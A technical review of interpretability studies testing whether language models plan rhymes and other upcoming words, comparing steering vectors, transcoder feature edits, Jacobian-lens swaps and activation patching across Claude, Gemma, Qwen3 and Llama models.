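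Some of the agreement between the graphs and the edits is automatic. A transcoder feature can affect many layers, so Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally from there. Before that layer, direct effects on other features must match the graph, whether or not the graph is right. The probe readings on edited Sokoban squares had the same problem. The researchers therefore give the most weight to what the model writes, because no such artefact affects it.

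The model's weights are not public, so people outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on the same model. A rhyme word is also a very simple plan. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model seems to represent alternative endings by activating several features at once, but that more complex plans can't each have their own feature. They don't know how features might combine to represent a longer plan, or how to edit such a plan.

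### Swapping rhymes in newer models

Anthropic returned to planned rhymes in July 2026 with a different method. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger and newer model. Instead of training a transcoder, they measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects what the model says. For each layer ℓ they computed

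J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the list near the end of the network, at the same token or a later one. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 pieces of text. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output weights gives one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Moving the activations along this vector makes the model, on average, more likely to output that token now or later. The method is called the *Jacobian lens* because a table of derivatives like J_ℓ is called a Jacobian.

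To replace one word with another, they measure how much of each word's vector the activations contain and exchange the two amounts. If the amounts are c_s for the original word's vector v_s and c_t for the new word's vector v_t, the edit is

h′ = h + (c_t − c_s)(v_s − v_t)

If the activations contain 0.9 of "fight" and 0.1 of "light" before the swap, they contain 0.1 of "fight" and 0.9 of "light" after it, and everything else stays the same. The activations determine the strength of the edit, so researchers don't have to choose a multiple such as six, which was a weakness of the earlier edits. The swap also removes the old plan and inserts the new one in a single step.

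Their rhyming example begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme also changed to suit it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the whole line as changing, but the paper reports a change in only the last two words.

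This supports the earlier finding in a second model, but the test is less precise because the researchers made the swap at every token, not just at the newline. The activations contained "light" when the model chose between "coming" and "morning", so "morning" may have become more likely because it often appears with "light". Making the swap only at the newline would test whether a stored plan was responsible.

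The rhyme swap is a single worked example. Gurnee and colleagues measured success rates on a different task, in which the model has to infer an unstated fact to reach an answer. For instance, when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, but it answers 6 when "ant" replaces "spider" in its activations. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new fact 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The method can therefore often replace an intermediate step in the model's reasoning, but these rates don't estimate how often it works for rhymes, because the model uses an inferred fact immediately, while it has to hold a rhyme for several words.

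In related tests, experimenters swapped one country, month, animal or number for another. Most of the swaps that failed were ones where the original word had appeared only weakly in the lens. If the same is true of rhymes, experimenters might be able to use the lens to predict which plans they can replace.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, excluding those for words the model was likely to say next. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote much worse sonnets than the unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, though its scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Writing poetry evidently depends on something in these vectors. But translation and summarising also suffered, so the result doesn't show that the sonnets got worse because planned rhymes were lost, just as erasing the Sokoban agent's memory didn't prove that the memory held a plan.

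The lens has vectors only for single-token words, and it shows which concepts are present but not how they fit together. Gurnee and colleagues try to extend it to longer phrases, but a plan with several parts would still be hard to read or replace. Their code for the lens is public and works on models with public weights, so other researchers can now measure how often a rhyme swap succeeds.

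## Steering rhymes and answers in open language models

Most of the evidence that Claude plans its rhymes comes from a handful of couplets and a model whose weights are private. Models with public weights allow much larger tests, and the two studies that ran such tests got partly conflicting results. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered 23 models and found evidence of planning in all of them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, examined one family of models and found little planning in couplets but clearer planning in simpler tasks.

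Both studies divide planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, an internal record of a later word or its sound causes the model to produce that word or sound. In *backward planning*, the same record shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model does *latent planning* only if a single internal representation both leads it to write a particular token and shapes the text leading up to it, and if the model writes at least one other token first. Completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" doesn't meet this definition. The model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" before any city, so that representation doesn't affect the word before "Austin".

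### A vector for a rhyme sound

Maar and colleagues used ten *rhyme families*, sets of words that share a sound such as "-ight", and steered between 20 pairs of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for most families. The team used 85 lines per family to compute the steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer from family 1 to family 2, they averaged the activations at one layer and one token over each set of lines and took the difference:

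s = 1.5 × (average for family 2 − average for family 1)

(The paper's formula has sums where this one has averages, but its text describes averages.) They added s at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and let the model write the second line. A multiplier of 1 often worked, but 1.5 or 2 gave more consistent results.

The team tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen3. For all but one, they tested both the *base* version, trained only to continue text, and the *instruction-tuned* version, trained further to follow requests. Each model wrote a second line 50 times for each of the 20 test lines, for a total of 1,000 couplets per condition.

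The best baseline is how often the unedited model rhymes, since an edit is unlikely to make a model that rhymes poorly do so reliably. The steering worked well by that standard, with edited models producing the new rhyme about as often as unedited ones produced the original. The exceptions were two of the weakest rhymers, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. Maar and colleagues show these rates in a bar chart without giving the numbers. In a side experiment on Gemma 2 9B, they built the steering vector from two features of a sparse autoencoder. It changed the rhyme from "-eep" to "-ight" in 832 of 1,000 attempts, apparently all on the same first line.

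The main results may slightly overstate how well steering works, because the team picked the layer and position where it worked best and doesn't describe using a separate set of lines to choose them. Steering was weaker when the target was a particular word. After a first line ending in "tight", it could shift the probability of ending on "night" or "light" by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. These models seem to represent the rhyme's sound more strongly than the particular word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, injecting a particular word usually worked.

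A high success rate is not by itself evidence of planning, because an edit at the last word of the first line might only change the model's record of how that word sounds. At the end of the second line, the model would then retrieve the sound of "pain" instead of "brick" and rhyme with that. Such an edit would resemble the ones that changed the cheese's location in the maze network's record. One output printed in the paper looks very much like this. After an edit away from "-ick", the model ended its line with "yore" and then wrote that "brick" and "fore" rhyme.

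### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

An edit shows backward planning only if it changes the words leading up to the new rhyme so that they fit it. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues measured this with a *regeneration* test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply the missing word. Without the first line, the model had no rhyme to match, so only the wording of the second line could favour one sound over another. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" makes "light" a likely ending even without a rhyme to match.

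The researchers estimated how often a rhyme family would turn up by chance, and every unedited model exceeded that rate. With the last word deleted, lines written under steering led back to the new family about as often as normal lines led back to their own. This is the study's best evidence on couplets, because deleting the last word would have removed the edit's effect if the edit had changed only that word.

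The test does not show how far ahead the preparation begins, since one adjective such as "golden" may be enough. For that, the team ran the unedited couplets through the model with and without steering and compared its predictions at every token of the second line. They counted the positions where the most likely next token changed and those where the *KL divergence* between the two sets of probabilities exceeded 1. If p is the unedited probability of a token and q the steered one, the divergence is

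KL = Σ p log(p/q)

summed over all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and steering changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log(4.5) + 0.1 × log(0.125), or about 1.15, so this position would count.

In one couplet, steering Gemma 3 27B from "-ee" to "-ight" changed its top prediction right after the first word of the line, from "it" to "all", but the divergence exceeded 1 only at a later comma. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally had more changed positions, though the position of the first change varied much less with size. These measures are weaker evidence than regeneration, because an edit that merely disrupted the model would also change its predictions, without making it prepare for a rhyme.

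### The last word, the newline and two attention heads

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in the middle layers, and even there it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suspect that some information about the original rhyme passes from the last word to the second line without going through the edited newline.

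They checked this in Gemma 3 27B by preventing later tokens from attending to one or both positions. Blocking both ruined the rhymes. When only one was blocked, the model still rhymed and planned well, although the regeneration scores were highest with neither blocked. The two positions are therefore partly redundant.

An attention layer contains several *heads*, each of which separately determines which earlier tokens to use. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the team found two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, that read from the direction of the steering vector. The team steered at the newline in layer 27, recorded these two heads' outputs at a later fork in the second line, and copied only those outputs into an unedited run.

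The table shows the results for four couplets. The scores are differences in *logits*, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. A positive score means that the model gives the first token of the steered continuation a higher probability than the first token of the original, and a negative score means the reverse.

| Original / steered continuation | Unedited | Steered | Two heads copied | Effect recovered |
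|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick / sun and rain | −2.6 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| in vain / quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing / bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| day and the night / the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

The last column is the change produced by the two heads divided by the change produced by steering. In the first row it is (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%. Copying the two heads can recover most of the effect without making the steered token more likely than the original. In the last row, the score remains negative with the heads copied, and the original token is still almost three times as likely.

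The heads read from the last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they contribute much to the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. Later MLP layers turn the copied information into predictions of specific words. The evidence comes from a small selection of couplets, examined at places where steering had a large effect. The experiments also tested only whether the two heads are sufficient. Restoring the heads' normal activations during a steered run would show whether the edit depends on them.

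### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A shorter test of preparation uses English articles, since a writer has to put "an" before "eye" but "a" before "heart". Maar and colleagues paired 20 nouns in this way. For each noun, they computed a vector from 13 questions that strongly hint at it and tested the edit on five more. They also used neutral questions that suit both nouns in a pair, such as one about an endangered large mammal for "elephant" and "whale".

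They added the vector at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Steering from "eye" to "heart" made "heart" and "a" more common and "an" less common. The articles shifted in the right direction in all 23 models, but the nouns were harder to control. When the question strongly suggested the other noun, the target noun came up far less often than it did in answer to questions that suggested it.

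This is informative because the article comes before the noun. An edit that replaced only the final word would leave the old article in place and produce "an heart". But the questions used to compute the vector differ in their articles as well as their nouns, so the vector might promote "a" directly. The article could then be steering the noun rather than the reverse, because the model is less likely to continue with "eye" once it has written "a".

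A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B addresses part of this objection. When asked how many keys are left after 4 of 7 are lost, the model normally continues "Now there" with "are 3". Steering it towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the team typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone can't account for the changed number.

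The keys question was unusually responsive to steering. Across the test questions with the answer "3", steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time and "1" only 9.0%. If the keys question was one of the ten tested, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%. In the other direction, steering produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never the target number "3", so the vector can evidently change the verb without changing the answer to match.

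Hanna and Ameisen tested the step from noun to article more directly. They studied five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, using a separate transcoder for each layer instead of the cross-layer version used on Claude. When the 14B model was given "Someone who handles financial records is", its features for "accountant" were active. These activated "say an" features, which promoted "an".

The researchers set the noun's features to zero in cases the model got right and multiplied them by five in cases it got wrong. When the correct article was "an", the first edit made "an" less likely and the second made it much more likely. When the correct article was "a", neither edit had much effect, probably because "a" is the default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

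They then repeated the boost while holding all the other features fixed, and it harmed the choice of article as often as it helped. The "accountant" features therefore affect the article mainly through later features that select it. Steering with a single vector can't isolate this link.

The ability grew with model size. The 14B model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between. On a similar task, the small models used the wrong verb even though they got the number right, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog". In a ten-sentence test in Chinese, where a noun determines which measure word comes before it, swapping the noun's features produced the expected measure word in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and up to 52.2% in larger ones. A Spanish version with "el" and "la" failed, mostly because the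 models had few features for the upcoming noun.

### Editing rhyme features in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines for couplets on 43 topics. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme and about 80% with at least a matching vowel.

Its features for rhymes represent pieces of sound. A rhyme with "stayed" involves one feature for the vowel and another for the final "d". The researchers identified such features automatically from the short word fragments that activate them most. This method rarely picks wrong features but misses quite a few right ones. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added those from a couplet with a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. They found both multipliers by manual search.

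In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the edited lines ended in an exact rhyme with the new sound, and up to 60% matched its vowel. Smaller models did worse. The 8B and 14B models rhyme only 60% of the time without an edit, so these results are fair, and they show that the models plan ahead.

#### How soon the edited line departs

To see whether the edit also affected the earlier words, the researchers counted how many tokens the edited and original lines share before they differ. If the original line began "Hope flickers where" and the edited line began "Hope flickers in", the shared prefix would be two words long. A shorter prefix means the edit changed the line sooner.

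Two lines can also diverge by chance, so the count needs a baseline. The original lines came from *greedy* decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, so repeating it would give the same line. For the baseline, the unedited model instead rewrote the line by *sampling* at temperature 1.0, which means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If an edit changes the line no sooner than sampling does, the change is not evidence of planning.

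In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, the edited lines diverged from the original no earlier than the sampled ones. In the 8B and 14B models they diverged earlier, even when the edited model used greedy decoding, which involves no randomness. Hanna and Ameisen don't place the 4B model in either group.

In the larger models, then, the edit affects words well before the rhyme. These early changes may not be useful, however, since damage to the model would also shorten the prefix. Editing random features at the same strength would test for such damage. The researchers ran this kind of control for articles and verbs but report none for couplets.

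#### Does the new wording help?

The researchers tested whether the changed words suit the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original and edited second lines, then had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often for both versions, so the edited wording gave it no advantage. Without steering, the model completed the edited wording with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that these models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning.

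Maar and colleagues judged models that included Qwen3 8B and 14B more favourably. The regeneration test removes the first line, so only the second line can indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test keeps the first line and the edit, so the model can take the new rhyme directly from them even if the second line's wording fits it poorly. The regeneration test could therefore detect a modest amount of preparation that Hanna and Ameisen's test would miss. The different results could also come from differences in the edits. Running the regeneration test on Hanna and Ameisen's edited lines would distinguish between the two explanations.

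The studies agree more on what happens late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of a line of poetry and make the model look back for the rhyme. Multiplying these features by five early in the second line made the rhyme come more than two tokens sooner in all but the smallest model. In a minority of couplets, they also found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". These findings and the two Gemma heads, which mostly act near the end of the line, suggest that much of the preparation in these models covers a short closing phrase rather than the whole line.

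### The two methods on one couplet

After the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B ended the next line with "every trick". Steering it with an averaged vector toward a rhyme with "pain" changed the ending to "sun and rain". No one has tried the feature method on this line, but the steps would be the same as for any other line.

| | Averaged steering vector | Transcoder features |
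|---|---|---|
| What it changes | All the activations at one layer and token, by the average difference between "-ain" and "-ick" lines | Selected sound features at the end of the line, down for "-ick" and up for "-ain" |
| What it needs | Example lines for both sounds and a search for the best layer and position | Transcoders for the model, a rule for finding rhyme features, and a search for the two strengths |
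| What it could miss | Copies of the rhyme at other layers or tokens, and the steps between the edit and the output | Sounds the transcoders don't capture, features the rule overlooks, and the reasons why attention moves information |

The vector takes less computing and is easier to apply to a new model. In the most capable models, a few example lines or even a single pair were enough to compute it. The team reported to the funding platform Manifund that computing for the whole study cost roughly $600 to $800. The vector's weakness is that it includes every average difference between the two sets of lines, even those unrelated to rhyme.

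Hanna and Ameisen used public transcoders. They estimate that their experiments take about a day on one large graphics processor, and they recommend 3 terabytes of disk space. For a model without transcoders, someone would first have to train them on up to billions of tokens. Transcoders let the researcher see which sounds the edit changes and follow their effects through later features, though boosting features sevenfold takes them well outside their normal range.

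### What happens to the rest of the line

Neither study scored the edited couplets for fluency or meaning. Maar and colleagues offer only sample outputs as evidence, and some are odd even without an edit. Without an edit, Gemma 2 9B wrote that the brick house stood as "a testament to stick". When edited towards "-ore", it described the house as "defying winter's core". Measuring any damage would require comparing edited lines with unedited ones, since nonsense in an edited line might not be caused by the edit.

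Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features that mark the end of a line and saw no loss of fluency when they read the results. Boosting the features that signal an approaching line end visibly damaged the text, producing strings of rhymes such as "Beneath the gray lay stray".

The researchers measured coherence only in prose. They steered the models towards particular words in the middle of simple children's stories, at three, five or seven times the features' normal strength, and had Claude judge whether the text made sense up to the target word. Claude agreed with a human check on 80% of 100 examples, and its errors were mostly failures to notice incoherence, so its scores are probably too generous. Steering counted as successful only if the text contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted its wording to prepare for the word, as in "had a recurring dream". Even the 14B model met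 all three conditions in only about 10% of cases. Larger models produced the target word more often than smaller ones, but their text was no more coherent.

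## Where in the text the rhyme plan is held

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, editing the planned rhyme changed the end of the line only when the researchers made the edit at the newline. The same edit doesn't work in most open models, although it should work in any model that rhymes well if language models generally store the plan there. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes strongly from the newline only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Later studies tried to find out whether the other models store the plan somewhere else or whether the experimenters were using the wrong tools to find it.

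### Readable in many models, used in one

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict, from a model's activations at a single token, which rhyming word it would write. On average, that word came about eight tokens after the newline between the couplet's two lines. In ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the newline did far better than this baseline. In the largest model of each family, they also beat probes on the first words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme.

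Larger models had a larger gap between the newline and the first token after it. In Gemma-3, the gap rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clear in the largest models but indistinguishable from zero in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

These probes don't show that a model has chosen its next rhyme by the time it reaches the newline. Attention might copy the sound of "fright" to the newline without any later step using the copy, and a probe that detects "fright" can predict "night" fairly well.

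To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched activations between pairs of prompts that differ in one word. In one pair, the first prompt contains "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the second has "fear" instead of "fright". Both continue with "and hoped that", and the model finishes the line. The researchers ran the "fright" prompt with activations copied from the "fear" prompt at one token, and counted how often the line rhymed with "fear". One patched line ended "someone would appear". They used five pairs of prompts and took 20 samples for each.

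The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they patched every layer at the chosen token.

| Model | Last word of the first line patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3 27B showed a substantial effect from patching the newline. The 7% for Qwen3 14B is probably due to chance rhymes, since the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B also scored 7% at the newline and only 1% at the last word. As controls, the researchers replaced the last word's activations with zeros or with activations from a sentence about the weather. Both controls produced the new rhyme occasionally at most, so the successful patches did more than disrupt the old rhyme.

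### The shift around layer 30

Patching one layer at a time shows when a model moves the rhyme from one token to another. Suppose one model copies the rhyme sound from the last word to the newline at layer 30, and the second line reads it from the newline at layer 40. In another model, the second line reads the sound directly from the last word at layer 50. A patch can affect only what later layers read, so the two models should respond differently:

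| Patch | Model that reads the newline | Model that reads the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Last word, layer 10 | New rhyme | New rhyme |
| Last word, layer 35 | Old rhyme | New rhyme |
| Newline, layer 10 | Old rhyme | Old rhyme |
| Newline, layer 35 | New rhyme | Old rhyme |

Patching the newline at layer 10 fails in the first model because the old rhyme arrives there later, at layer 30.

Gemma-3 27B, which has 62 layers, behaved like the first model. Patching the last word worked in the early layers and became much less effective around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. Patching the newline worked best at layer 33, where 63% of the lines had the new rhyme. This figure is imprecise because there were only five prompt pairs (95% interval 48% to 78%), but the shift was consistent across the pairs. Gemma treats the comma between the last word and the newline as a separate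 token, and patching it had almost no effect.

Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B behaved like the second model. Patching the last word worked throughout the network, and patching the newline did almost nothing at any layer. These models seem to keep attending to the rhyme word of the first line while they write the second. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in Qwen3 that suggest how. "End of line" features at the end of the first line mark where to look, and the model looks back there for the rhyme near the end of the second line. The rhyme's sound features then stay active until the model writes a rhyming word.

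Gemma-3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to the newline, so it can also use the last word directly. It may normally use the newline and fall back on the last word, in which case ablating the newline alone would not reveal the newline's usual role.

Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme, and their prompts supplied the first words of the second line. Their experiments therefore locate the information that decides the last word, but don't test whether that information also shapes the words leading up to it.

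### Five heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3 27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect. So they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the newline to the last word, and replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads together. Replacing up to three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

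To check that these heads get the rhyme from the last word, the researchers used *path patching*, which lets a change through only along a chosen route. It has two stages:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activations replaced by those from the "fear" prompt, and record what each head outputs at the newline.
2. Run the "fright" prompt again with its own last word, and substitute the recorded outputs of the chosen heads at the newline.

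In the second run, the new rhyme could reach the output only through those five heads, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30, and it appeared in 57% of lines. That is about 90% of the 63% that the researchers achieved by replacing all of the newline's activations at the best single layer. Random sets of heads, control heads chosen for their attention to the comma, and the MLP layers had no effect.

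The 90% figure is a rough estimate, because its interval extends above 100% and the researchers found that five heads worked best by testing different numbers of heads on the same prompt pairs. With 15 heads, the rate fell to 32%. The general route is better established than the exact set of heads, because the controls stayed at zero for every number of heads tested.

These heads handle an earlier step than the two heads Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B, which carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second.

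### A stress test of the newline result

In April 2026, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported replicating the position result from Claude in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A July revision corrected the claim. The edit worked only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, and had no effect at the newline.

Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), a stress test, examines this discrepancy across seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme sound, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one prompt, the third line of a poem ends in "about" and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", repeating the edit at every token and at eight strengths.

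The edit worked best at the final token in six combinations and at the second-to-last token in the seventh. The injected word reached a probability of 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B, but only 0.9% in one Qwen3 combination and less than 0.001% in the other four.

Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairs of a prompt and a new rhyme from earlier experiments. The edit had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and the effect was always strongest at the final token. The injected word's probability never rose above 3.3 times the background level at the newline, but it could rise by a factor of millions at the final token.

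| Claim from the Claude experiment | Result in the small open models |
|---|---|
| The edit works at only one position | Recovered |
| That position is the newline | Not recovered |
| Features for the planned word are active at the newline before the model writes the line | Not recovered |

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. When Jacopin injected random features, they also usually had their largest effect at the final token, though it was far smaller. An edit there acts on the next word directly, while an edit at an earlier token has to pass through attention. A single sharp peak may therefore show only where an edit most affects the output, rather than where the plan is held. In Claude, the peak was evidence of planning because it came well before the rhyme.

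#### Letting the model write the whole line

Jacopin ended the prompt at the newline before the fourth line and made the edit there, because a model with only one word left to write has little to plan. Jacopin tested four combinations of model and transcoder and sampled 8,640 lines in total.

In one Gemma set-up, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rest of the line showed no sign of a changed plan. For example, "Around the beach he soon found out" keeps the original rhyme. In the same set-up, the number of lines that ended in the new rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of those lines had only repeated "around". When Jacopin excluded lines where the injected word appeared before the end, the count was 20 without the edit and 4 with it. Jacopin devised this recount after seeing the results, but neither count is close to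 the 70% success rate in Claude.

#### What the feature search could miss

Jacopin found the features used in the edits by comparing each feature's output vector with the model's vocabulary. This search finds only features whose output vectors point to a rhyme word, so it would miss any feature that influences the rhyme through several later steps without pointing to a particular word. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced backwards from a completed line to the features that had contributed to it.

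Jacopin also checked every active feature at the newline for signs of the upcoming rhyme. Features with these signs were no more common there than in the middle of a line. This check also relied on output vectors, so it has the same limitation.

Patching avoids the problem because it needs no features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line and copied the newline's activations at every layer from one poem to the other. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed reliably enough for this test. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have detected a success rate as low as 1.4%. The copied activations did differ between the poems, so the newline held some information about the rhyme word that the model apparently didn't use.

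This is the best evidence in the stress test against a plan at the newline, though it comes from a single model. Jacopin's controls show that the patch was applied correctly, but none shows that the same procedure can change the rhyme from another position. Patching the last word of the third line would test this. If that changed the rhyme, the failure at the newline would be much more convincing.

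### Why the results differ

**Model size** explains part of the pattern. The newline matters in Gemma-3 27B but not in the smaller Gemma-3 models, and the models in Jacopin's stress test were all small. Jacopin assumes Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than those, though Anthropic has not published its size. But size alone can't explain the pattern, because steering at the newline works in Gemma 2 9B, while patching there fails in the larger Gemma-3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B.

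Model family also matters, since both open models with a strong newline effect are Gemma models. But the smaller Gemma-3 models don't show a strong effect, so belonging to the family is not enough. The way Gemma divides text can't alone explain the effect, because the smaller models split the comma from the newline just as the 27B model does. Some other difference in architecture or training must be involved, and Ma and Rui leave open what it is.

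Maar and colleagues found a related difference between the two models without editing anything. In Gemma 2 9B, a sparse-autoencoder feature for words rhyming with "night" was also active at the newline after a couplet's first line, but not after the second, when no further rhyme is due. The equivalent feature in Llama 3.1 8B was no more active at the newline than on words with a different sound. These results match where steering works in each model, but they cover only one feature per model.

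Transcoder quality can change the apparent strength of an edit by several orders of magnitude. Two transcoders for the same Qwen3 0.6B model gave very different results in the stress test. But transcoder quality can't explain why edits at the newline fail in the larger Qwen3 and Llama models, since Ma and Rui used no transcoders.

The choice of features is a more serious problem for the stress test. In one combination, replacing a single injected feature increased the best effect from 3.5 times the starting probability to 33,860 times. The features may also have been the wrong kind. A feature that makes the model output "around" immediately is poorly suited to making it plan to output "around" six words later, and the steered lines are consistent with that kind of feature. The main reason to think the newline is unimportant in Gemma 2 2B is therefore the patching results, which don't depend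 on features.

Adding a vector instead of patching changes how reliable the edit is, but makes little difference to where it works. Ma and Rui repeated their main test with averaged steering vectors and found the same shift in Gemma-3 27B, with newline success rates of 85% to 95% in layers 30 to 40. The vectors still failed at the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B.

The evidence best supports the view that models really differ in where they hold the rhyme plan, depending on both size and family. Researchers can miss a plan at the newline if they choose the wrong features, but that can't explain the whole pattern.

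Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first would run Jacopin's feature search on Gemma-3 27B, where patching at the newline works. If the features it finds still fail to redirect the line from there, their failure in smaller models would be weak evidence about whether those models plan. The second would patch the newline and the last word in every size of Gemma 2. If the shift appears at 9B, that would confirm the steering result with a second method and show that the shift can occur with far fewer than 27 billion parameters. Explaining why Gemma-3 12B lacks the shift would then require comparing how the models were built and trained.

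### Choosing where to make the edit

An edit site that works in one model may not work in another, even within the same family. Editing the activations at the newline can change the rhyme in Gemma-3 27B, but Qwen3 32B barely uses its newline activations for the rhyme. A probe could make this difference harder to notice, because it could correctly predict the rhyme from the newline in Qwen3 32B. Editing the activations there to change the probe's prediction would still leave the rhyme unchanged.

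Researchers therefore have to test for the site in each model. Patching takes little compute. Ma and Rui needed only five prompt pairs to find the shift in Gemma-3 27B, while computing their steering vectors took 1,000 runs before any testing. Five pairs are too few to measure how reliable an edit is, so anyone who wants to use the edit for control would need a larger test afterwards.

Patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme at least 42% of the time in every model with 3 billion parameters or more that Ma and Rui tested, so that word is the safer place to start. But a successful edit there doesn't show that the model had already chosen a rhyme.

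## What else an edit changes, and how to find out

The studies of routes and rhymes measured how often their edits worked, but few of the edits' other effects. More evidence comes from research on steering language models towards general traits and topics, such as flattering the user or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Those edits change a tendency rather than a plan, so their success rates don't apply to edits of plans. But experimenters usually make them with steering vectors, so many of the same things can go wrong.

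### Edits that push the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how steering affects individual inputs, whereas most earlier work had reported averages. They used 40 sets of two-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes, and two chat models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each set, they computed a steering vector by comparing answers that show a trait with answers that don't, added it at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how the model's preference between the two answers changed. In several sets, raising the strength made the model less likely to prefer the answer showing the trait on almost half the questions.

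Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers labelled the desired answer A as often as B, but some vectors worked better when it was A and others when it was B. Balancing the labels doesn't remove this bias, because the bias is in how strongly the model responds to the edit, not in which letter it prefers.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute the vectors, on 36 sets of questions and one of the same models. All seven kinds of vector moved the average in the right direction, but about a third of individual questions moved in the wrong one. The share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. Both results can easily be true at once. If two-thirds of the questions move by +2 and one-third by −1, the average is still a respectable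 +1. (These are shifts in preference, so a reversed shift doesn't always change the answer the model gives.)

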